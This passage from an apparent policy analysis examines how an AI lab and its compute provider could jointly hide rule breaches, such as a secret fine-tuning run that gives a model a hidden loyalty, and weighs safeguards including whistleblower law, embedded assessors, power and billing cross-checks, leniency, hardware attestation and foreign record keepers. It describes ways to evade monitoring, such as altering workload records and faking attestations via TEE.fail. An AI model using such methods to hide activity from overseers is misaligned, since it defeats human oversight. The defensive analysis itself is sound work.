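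Google's own status as a frontier developer doesn't help much either, because a protected report has to concern "the frontier developer's activities", which most naturally means the employer's own. The rule would probably not protect a Google engineer who reported Anthropic, even if the engineer's job was to assess risk.

California's general whistleblower law is more useful. It protects employees who report to a public body what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, and its text does not require the violator to be their employer. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff who are not covered employees. A lab that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, so a provider's employee in California could report the lab. The whistleblower law may not protect an engineer at Colossus 1, which is in Memphis, Tennessee.

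New York's general whistleblower law protects reports about "an activity, policy or practice of the employer". An engineer at a compute provider in New York would therefore have to argue that the provider had done something wrong by helping the lab. An engineer who saw only the lab's wrongdoing would be poorly protected.

The EU offers the clearest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers breaches at a worker's own organisation and at any other they deal with through their job. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer at a data centre in Ireland could therefore report a lab that rented chips there on reasonable suspicion, without proof. The report must concern a breach of EU law, so a breach of company policy alone might not count.

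The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US federal law, protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Jennifer Sharkey, a former banker at JPMorgan Chase, relied on it after raising suspicions about a client. A jury found for her in 2017, but the judge threw out the verdict the next year.

An employee's legal protection can also depend on whom they tell. Paul Somers, an executive at the data-centre company Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use the stronger protections of the later Dodd-Frank Act because he had not told the SEC before he was dismissed. An engineer who reported an unexplained training job only to a manager could make the same mistake.

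Another law protects federal contractors' employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. In 2026 the House took up a bill to extend this protection to retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to the debate published by govinfo. Newsroom America lists a Senate bill of the same name on the House's schedule for 30 November. Extending the protection would help an engineer whose employer was under pressure from the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of dangers from AI more directly, has not advanced since it was introduced in May 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

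### What standard cloud terms allow

Published cloud terms give a provider good reasons not to look at a customer's work. In its standard customer agreement, Amazon promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. Google's standard terms treat customers' data as confidential and allow disclosure when legal process requires it. Google must first try to warn the customer, unless something such as a secrecy order forbids it. The warning would usually go to the lab, and its leaders could use the time to destroy evidence.

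These promises protect file contents much more clearly than workload records. A provider can compare a lab's chip-hours with its announced runs without opening any of the lab's data. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason for failing to notice a month-long job on 100,000 chips that matches nothing the lab has declared, even though it is a good reason not to read the lab's code.

Acceptable-use rules mainly forbid illegal, fraudulent or harmful activity, so they can't replace training rules. A lab that breaks only its own policy may still comply with the acceptable-use rules. Amazon's terms let it investigate a suspected violation and suspend an account that could expose Amazon or others to liability. Google's terms usually give the customer 24 hours to correct a violation before suspension. Neither company has promised regulators that it will use these powers.

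Large labs negotiate their own contracts, and the published versions of Anthropic's have long redactions. The standard terms show what providers normally offer, not what Amazon or Google agreed with Anthropic.

### Whether reporting a lab could end its contract

Anthropic can end its largest cloud contracts only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. If a provider reported Anthropic's leaders, they might therefore argue that the report was such a breach.

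The lab's argument would be weak if the law had compelled the report, because confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. It would also be fairly weak if the provider had volunteered evidence of a crime, since US courts are reluctant to enforce a promise to keep a crime secret. It would be strongest if the lab had broken only a voluntary policy, because the provider would then have revealed a customer's lawful business without having to.

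Even then, the lab would have to show that the breach was serious. American courts look mainly at how much of the bargain the injured party lost and whether the other side can remedy the breach. Anthropic signed these contracts to get computing power, which it would still be getting. But a provider cannot take back a secret it has told a regulator. Anthropic might say that the breach could not be remedied, while the provider would say that it had remedied the breach by sending the regulator nothing more.

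A court would probably side with the provider in most versions of this dispute, but the sums are large enough for even a weak claim to matter. Amazon's contract guarantees it at least $110 billion. If Amazon's lawyers saw a 5% chance that a report would let Anthropic leave at the start of the contract, the expected loss of revenue would be $5.5 billion.

SpaceX has less protection, because its notice clause will let Anthropic leave from early 2027 without alleging a breach.

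Switching off the chips would be riskier for a provider than reporting the lab. The lab is paying for computing power, so it could much more easily present a mistaken suspension as a serious breach than a mistaken report. A suspension could also interrupt service to the lab's customers and expose the provider to a claim for damages. The provider could switch the chips back on and argue that it had remedied the breach, but a lawyer who doubted the evidence would still advise leaving them on until a court or regulator ordered otherwise.

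## Designing safeguards that hold if both leaderships break the rules

If the leaders of a lab and of its compute provider both want to hide a breach, a safeguard works only if it depends on someone neither can fire, pay off or order to keep quiet. An ordinary compliance department doesn't meet that condition. Some outsiders already work inside labs, but the other safeguards would need new company rules, laws, changes to chips or agreements between governments, and most would take longer to set up.

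### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access to a lab who reports independently of it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models.

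A team that can watch training and question researchers may learn what a computing job was for. The provider cannot learn this from its workload records, which show only that the job ran.

METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still demand the removal of certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, and has the final say on what qualifies. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thought the removals were justified.

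METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a lab can remove from an outside assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader power than it had described in October. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it had to leave out. A House of Commons committee asked for the missing material, but White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

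Under earlier terms Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the review attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limits and not to Anthropic's safeguards. This is a good sign, but executives have much less to fear from a critical review of safety methods than from evidence of their own misconduct.

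OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want.
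- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks is a search for undeclared training. METR's first assessment covers one very large run, but a small fine-tuning job that the lab never mentions might be enough to give a model a secret loyalty.

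The publication terms also leave OpenAI's leaders considerable power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the executives would at least read them.

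Employees who want to report something face another obstacle because Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which could alert the leaders the employee wanted to report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

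Neither lab's published terms mention the compute provider's records. METR's team at Anthropic may well see the lab's own compute figures, but the lab's leaders could alter those. Each lab could close this gap by instructing its providers to send workload records straight to the assessor. The Stored Communications Act would not prevent this, because the lab would have consented. The assessor could then ask about any job that appeared in the provider's records but not in the lab's.

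With those records, assessors would be a useful defence against side payments, because the leaders would have to deceive them as well as silence the provider. They could also help when the lab and the provider are under common control, since they do not work for the company that owns the chips. They would do less against state pressure, because an American nonprofit has no right to see classified work, and a lab that invited assessors in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

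Payment is also a problem when it comes from the company being evaluated. Gujarat's polluting factories paid their own auditors, with poor results. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for similar work, because no pooled or government fund exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. A trial that METR and Anthropic are discussing would be better in this respect, because METR would use its own money.

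### Disclosing revenue from firms the provider invests in

The SEC could make providers' financial ties easier to see by requiring cloud companies to publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from firms in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes. Lee (2026) proposes this disclosure in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, and argues that the SEC already has the authority to write the rule without waiting for Congress.

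Lee is concerned that cloud companies finance some of the demand for their own services, which makes the market look larger than it is. Knowing how much of a provider's revenue comes from labs it has financed would also help someone judge whether the provider is independent. This figure would include revenue from labs that the usual definition of a related party can miss because the provider holds only non-voting shares or convertible notes.

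Comparing a lab's payments with its provider's cloud revenue is more informative than comparing them with the provider's total revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, while Azure's revenue was a little over $100 billion. The OpenAI money would have been nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue if all of it had counted as Azure revenue, but the true proportion is lower because some of it was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales.

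Providers already have these figures, so the rule would be easy to follow, though they might object to revealing how much a customer spends. If Microsoft reported a single percentage, it would combine OpenAI and Anthropic. A better rule would require providers to report a figure for each lab, along with the value of their stake in it.

A regulator can learn from disclosure which providers have the most reason to stay silent, and therefore where to look harder, but disclosure does not prevent any of the three kinds of failure. It would reveal nothing about SpaceX's own lab, because a company earns no revenue from itself, and nothing about a government's private demands.

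### Recusal, ownership limits and outside compliance staff

A provider could bar executives from deciding whether to report a lab if they own shares in the lab, used to work there or are close to its leaders, and leave the decision to directors without such ties. A company can adopt this rule immediately and at almost no cost. It would make it harder for a lab to avoid being reported by offering one executive a favour, such as a future job. But those directors would still be responsible for a company whose investment in the lab might lose billions of dollars in value. At SpaceX, if Musk stepped aside, the decision could pass only to people who work with him.

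Limiting how much of a lab its provider may own would reduce the provider's financial interest in staying silent, but a modest limit would have little effect. At the offering price, Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic were worth about $289 billion and would come to 23.6% of the company if all the notes converted. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that reporting would cost Amazon 10% of the stake's value, and that staying silent and being exposed would cost 40% plus a $10 billion fine. On those assumptions, Amazon would stay silent if it put the chance of exposure below 23%. A 5% cap would reduce the stake to about $61 billion and the threshold to 18%. A 1% cap would lower the threshold to about 8%.

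Amazon would have to sell well over $200 billion of holdings to meet either cap, which could depress Anthropic's share price and make it harder for future labs to raise money. A ban on new investment wouldn't require that sale, but it would leave existing ties in place.

Ramzanali, in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, proposes a more drastic remedy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell their cloud businesses, and no large cloud company could also run AI models. Ramzanali wants to increase competition and cites as precedents the laws that separated railways from coal mines and banks from commerce. The rule would end Google's common control of an AI lab and its compute provider, because another company would own the data centres that Google DeepMind uses.

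The railway precedent also shows how such a rule can fail. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying goods they had produced themselves or had an interest in. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only owned shares. A law separating cloud providers from AI labs would have to cover shares and convertible notes, or the companies could use them to rebuild the same ties.

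Separation could also make the provider more dependent on the lab as a customer. Anthropic's minimum payments are a larger share of AWS's sales than of Amazon's as a whole, so losing the contract would hurt an independent AWS more. Ramzanali's proposal to make cloud companies treat customers equally might help, because a provider that had to offer every lab similar terms would find it harder to hide a side payment in an unusually generous price.

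A less disruptive option is to put outside staff inside the provider. A regulator or court would appoint a small compliance unit, funded by a levy on all large providers, and the provider's executives could not dismiss its members. The unit would read the billing and scheduling systems, compare large jobs with the lab's declared runs and report any mismatch to someone outside. Twenty engineers at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in a little over two hours.

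American prosecutors already use something similar. After HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop money laundering, the bank had to accept an outside monitor for five years. The monitor could inspect the bank, but an appeals court refused in 2017 to make his report public. A compliance unit's findings could also stay secret if they went to a single agency.

This unit would address side payments to the company. It would also work if the lab and its compute provider were under common control, provided that the owner could not appoint the unit's members or withhold data from them. Members might come to sympathise with colleagues they saw every day, so the regulator should rotate them. If the government wanted the breach, it could appoint members who would ignore it.

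### Comparing records held by different companies

Heim and colleagues noted that neither the 2023 US order nor the EU's AI Act had developed practical ways to gather evidence, such as random inspections. One way would be to compare a provider's workload records with records of the same activity that other companies kept for their own reasons. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, power suppliers know how much electricity a site used, and the provider's other customers know what they bought.

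Suppose a seller's invoices show that a data centre has 100,000 chips, which could work for up to 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Assume that a busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and an idle one 0.4 kilowatts. The provider secretly runs a job of 10 million chip-hours, then deletes it from its records and lists the chips as idle.

| | What happened | Altered records |
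|---|---|---|
| Busy chip-hours | 64 million | 54 million |
| Idle chip-hours | 8 million | 18 million |
| Electricity these figures imply | 92.8 gigawatt-hours | 82.8 gigawatt-hours |
| Electricity supplier's meter | 92.8 gigawatt-hours | 92.8 gigawatt-hours |

The altered records leave 10 gigawatt-hours unexplained, or about 11% of the electricity the site used. Hot weather or an unusual mix of jobs might explain a few per cent, but a gap this large would justify an inspection.

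If the provider instead claimed to have only 86,000 chips, the chip seller's invoices would contradict it. If it said that another customer had run the job, that customer's bills would be 10 million chip-hours short, or $20 million at $2 per chip-hour. The provider would therefore need another company's help with either lie, so more people would have to keep the secret.

But the provider could say that it had used the chips itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models and run large businesses on their own machines, and no outside customer would have a bill for that work. To prevent this, providers would also have to declare their own large jobs, and inspectors would have to check a sample.

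Comparing records from several providers would catch a run that a lab had divided among them. If the lab split the earlier run of 69 million chip-hours equally between three providers, each would see only 23 million. Someone with all three sets of records could add up the chip-hours and ask whether the jobs belonged to one model.

The method is much worse at finding small jobs. The shorter run in the earlier example needed 694,000 chip-hours. Hiding it in this data centre would leave about 0.7 gigawatt-hours unexplained, less than 1% of the total, and normal variation would probably conceal it.

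The companies already keep most of these records, so the main tasks are setting up an office to compare them and protecting commercial secrets. The office would need legal authority to demand the records, since a power company has no reason to volunteer them. Comparing records works best against side payments. It also helps when a lab and its compute provider are under common control, because even SpaceX buys chips from other companies. A site can avoid part of the check by generating its own electricity, as Musk's data centres in Memphis have done with gas turbines, but then the gas supplier has records. A government could order all these companies to stay silent, but more people would then know that there was something to hide.

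### Giving each side a reason to confess

Two leaderships that collude have to trust each other. Competition authorities undermine this kind of trust in cartels by offering leniency to the first member to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity from prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, and its cooperating employees are usually protected too. The other members face the full penalty, so each has to worry that another will confess first.

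Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examines twenty years of American cartel cases. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so Miller used changes in the number discovered. If leniency works, discoveries should jump as members of existing cartels rush to confess, then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form. The cases followed that pattern after 1993. Miller's model implied that the leniency policy had cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and cartel fines also rose during the 1990s, which may account for some of the change.

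We can use the break-even example to estimate how leniency would affect a compute provider. Suppose Amazon has already helped hide a breach, and confessing would cost it 10% of its $238.7 billion stake. Without leniency it would also pay the $10 billion fine, so confession would cost $33.9 billion, and it would keep silent if it put the chance of exposure below 32%. Leniency would remove the fine and lower that threshold to 23%.

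Fear that the other side will confess first could be a stronger reason to confess than avoiding the fine. If Amazon thought there was a 25% chance that someone at the lab would confess first, it would do better to confess itself. The lab's leaders would have to make the same guess about Amazon. But a lab and its provider might find it easier to trust each other than cartel members do. Cartel members are competitors and may be glad to see one another punished, while a provider that owns much of a lab would suffer when the lab did.

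Current US cartel policy covers agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, and would not normally cover a provider that helped a lab hide a training run. Congress would have to make the underlying breach an offence before immunity from punishment had any value. The public would also have to accept one guilty company going free.

Leniency for companies does not help when one company controls both the lab and its compute provider, because there is no second company to confess. Immunity for individual executives would help in that case. Neither would work if the government wanted the breach, since nobody would expect prosecution.

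#### Rewards for employees

An employee can expose the collusion even if the leaders of both companies keep it secret. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. At those rates, an award on a $10 billion fine would be at least $1 billion. But California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not make up for a lost career.

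*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) gives some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. It covers alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

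Even a modest change in employees' willingness to speak could affect the provider's choice. In Grimes's model of leaks, a group of 20 has a 23% chance of exposing a secret within five years if each member has about a 0.27% chance of exposing it each year. That annual chance is roughly 11 times the rate in the FBI case. An award worth many years' pay might plausibly produce an increase that large among people who have proof.

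An existing whistleblower reward could apply if a lab sold the federal government a secretly loyal model as an ordinary one. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that defrauds the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The whistleblower can continue if the Justice Department declines to take part, but the department can also ask a judge to dismiss the case. The act therefore gives some protection if officials ignore the case, but much less if the administration wants it to end.

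Whistleblower awards can give employees a reason to report collusion even when one company controls both the lab and the chips, so they are more useful there than leniency for companies. They also encourage some false reports, which an agency could limit by paying only when records support the accusation.

#### Divided supervision and hidden pay

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) extends Tirole's approach to two regulators. A single regulator that holds all the information about a company has a lot to offer in return for a bribe. If two regulators each hold part of the information, neither can guarantee the company's safety and neither knows exactly what the other has found, so the company gains less by bribing one of them.

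In the earlier example, a lab gained $10 billion from a provider's silence and 80% of each side payment reached the provider, so the provider needed an $8 billion reward to report honestly. As a simplified case, suppose a second provider has enough evidence to expose the same breach and a 50% chance of reporting it. The first provider's silence is then worth only $5 billion to the lab on average, so a $4 billion reward would be enough.

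A government could send labs' declarations to one agency and providers' workload records to another, and require the agencies to compare them. The two agencies should answer to different officials. A federal department and a state regulator would be harder to pressure at once than two federal departments. This arrangement costs more because staff duplicate some work, and it fails if the agencies agree to stay silent or if each assumes the other is checking.

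In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang suggest hiding from the company how much its monitor would lose by taking a bribe. Suppose a lab executive would gain $10 million from an undetected breach and lose $10 million if the monitor reported it. If every monitor would refuse a bribe below $8 million, the executive could offer $8 million and keep $2 million. To remove that profit, the authority would have to raise the smallest bribe every monitor would accept to $10 million.

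Now suppose that half the monitors would accept $2 million, the other half would refuse anything below $10 million, and the executive cannot tell them apart. An offer of $2 million has a 50% chance of earning the executive $8 million and a 50% chance of costing the executive $10 million, for an average loss of $1 million. An offer of $10 million would always succeed but would leave no profit. The authority has deterred the bribe even though the monitors' average price is only $6 million.

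Secretly randomizing pay could work for individual compliance staff, but not for Amazon as a company, since its holdings in Anthropic are public. Monitors might also reveal their contracts to attract a better offer. Ortner and Chassang found that whether random incentives help depends on what the two sides already know about each other, so an authority would have to test the scheme before relying on it.

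### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. This could let an outside party collect evidence directly from a data centre, without relying on the lab's or the provider's account.

The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, a secret number the chip uses to sign messages. It also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The outside party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines this with a fingerprint of its low-level software, signs the result and returns it. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old answer.

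A valid answer to a remote attestation request proves that a genuine chip was running a particular version of its software when it answered. It doesn't show which model the chip was training, what the training data contained or why the lab wanted the run. Even if a more advanced system proved that a lab had used approved training code, the training examples could still have given the model a secret loyalty.

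Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they hold and that the lab keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would check chips at random, match the fingerprints to those records and repeat parts of the training. If a hidden run used 10,000 of a lab's 500,000 chips, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Someone would have to change the chips' software to record the fingerprints, and the chips would have to keep them until the inspection.

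The outside party also needs a complete list of chips, which could come from chip sellers' delivery records, so that it can tell when a response is missing. The provider might say that a chip that didn't respond was broken, so inspectors would have to look at some of the machines.

Whoever holds the manufacturer's main signing key could certify a false chip. Nvidia holds the key for its own chips, and it owns shares in Anthropic. Google and Amazon design many of the chips they rent to Anthropic, so unless someone else held the key, the provider would be certifying its own evidence. The manufacturer would still have a strong reason to be honest, since customers who caught it issuing false certificates might stop trusting all its chips. A regulator could also require a second signature from a body with no stake in either company.

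Another problem is that the provider owns the building and so has physical access to the servers. In 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted signing keys from Intel processors and faked attestations. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections could make such tampering riskier for the provider, but they would add to the cost.

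Attestation would help most against side payments, because a provider could no longer hide a job just by editing its own files. It would help under common control only if an independent body held the keys. A government might still order a manufacturer to sign something false. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could force a company to sign software.

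### Record keepers in a second country

A safeguard against government pressure needs someone whom that government cannot easily command. A provider could send daily copies of its workload records to an independent body in another country. If American officials later ordered the provider to delete an entry, the foreign copy would remain.

The body that keeps a copy of the records would have to be separate from the provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. A foreign office of Amazon or Microsoft would also follow instructions from headquarters. An independent body could disclose the records to American investigators when a court required it, but would not have to destroy its copy.

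A serious objection to workload records is that they could weaken security by revealing where a lab trains its strongest models, when it starts a run and how much computing power it has. A foreign government could use this information to help its own companies or plan an attack. Spies might also find the record keeper easier to infiltrate than a large cloud company. If the provider also did military work, the records might reveal a lawful secret programme.

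The provider could reduce this risk by sending only a fingerprint of each day's records. The fingerprint would disclose nothing useful, but if anyone later changed the records, they would no longer match it. An investigator would still need the original records from the provider, because the fingerprint can expose tampering but can't restore deleted information. It also can't detect a job that the provider never recorded.

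A stronger version would store encrypted copies abroad and divide the decryption key between, for example, an American court, the foreign record keeper and an independent auditor, so that any two of them could open the records together. The foreign record keeper could not read the records alone, but it and the auditor could open them even if the American government objected. The government might therefore refuse to allow the arrangement for records it considered sensitive.

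Labs are unlikely to accept foreign scrutiny just because another government asks. White's refusal to give the House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report shows how little access a foreign legislature may get without the legal power to demand it. The United States and a trusted ally would probably have to agree on the scheme, and the providers would need a binding duty to take part.

Even if a second country holds copies of the provider's records, both governments might want the same rules broken. Close allies share intelligence and could keep each other's secrets, while a less friendly country would be more independent but harder to trust with the records. The copies are also of little use if the provider sends false information from the start, so they would work best alongside power readings, chip sellers' records or attestations from the chips.

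### Which safeguards address which routes

The table lists the safeguards roughly in order of how soon someone could use them. "Partly" means a safeguard would make a breach harder to hide but has an important gap.

| Safeguard | Side payments | Common control | State pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Partly; better if they receive the provider's records | Partly, while the lab lets them stay | Little help with classified work |
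| Disclosure of revenue from labs the provider invests in | Shows the motive but does not remove it | No | No |
| Recusal | Partly, against favours to executives | No | No |
| Limits on shareholdings | Partly, if the limit is very low | No | No |
| Separation of clouds from labs | Partly, but dependence on the contract may grow | Yes, if the law also covers shares and notes | No |
| Compliance unit appointed and paid from outside | Yes, if it has full access | Partly, if the owner cannot control it | No, if the same government appoints it |
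| Comparison of records | Yes for large runs, poor for small ones | Partly, unless the company can pass the job off as its own | Partly, because more companies must stay silent |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Yes, if the breach is an offence | Only for individuals | No |
| Whistleblower awards | Yes, if employees have proof | Yes, if employees have proof | Partly, if an independent body can pay |
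| Divided supervision | Yes | Partly | Partly, if the supervisors answer to different governments |
| Monitors' pay hidden from the lab | Partly, for individual monitors | Little help | No |
| Hardware attestation | Partly; it proves activity but not purpose | Partly, if an outsider holds the keys | Little help if the government can press the key holder |
| Record keepers in a second country | Partly, against later deletion | Partly, against later deletion | Yes against later deletion, unless both governments want the breach |
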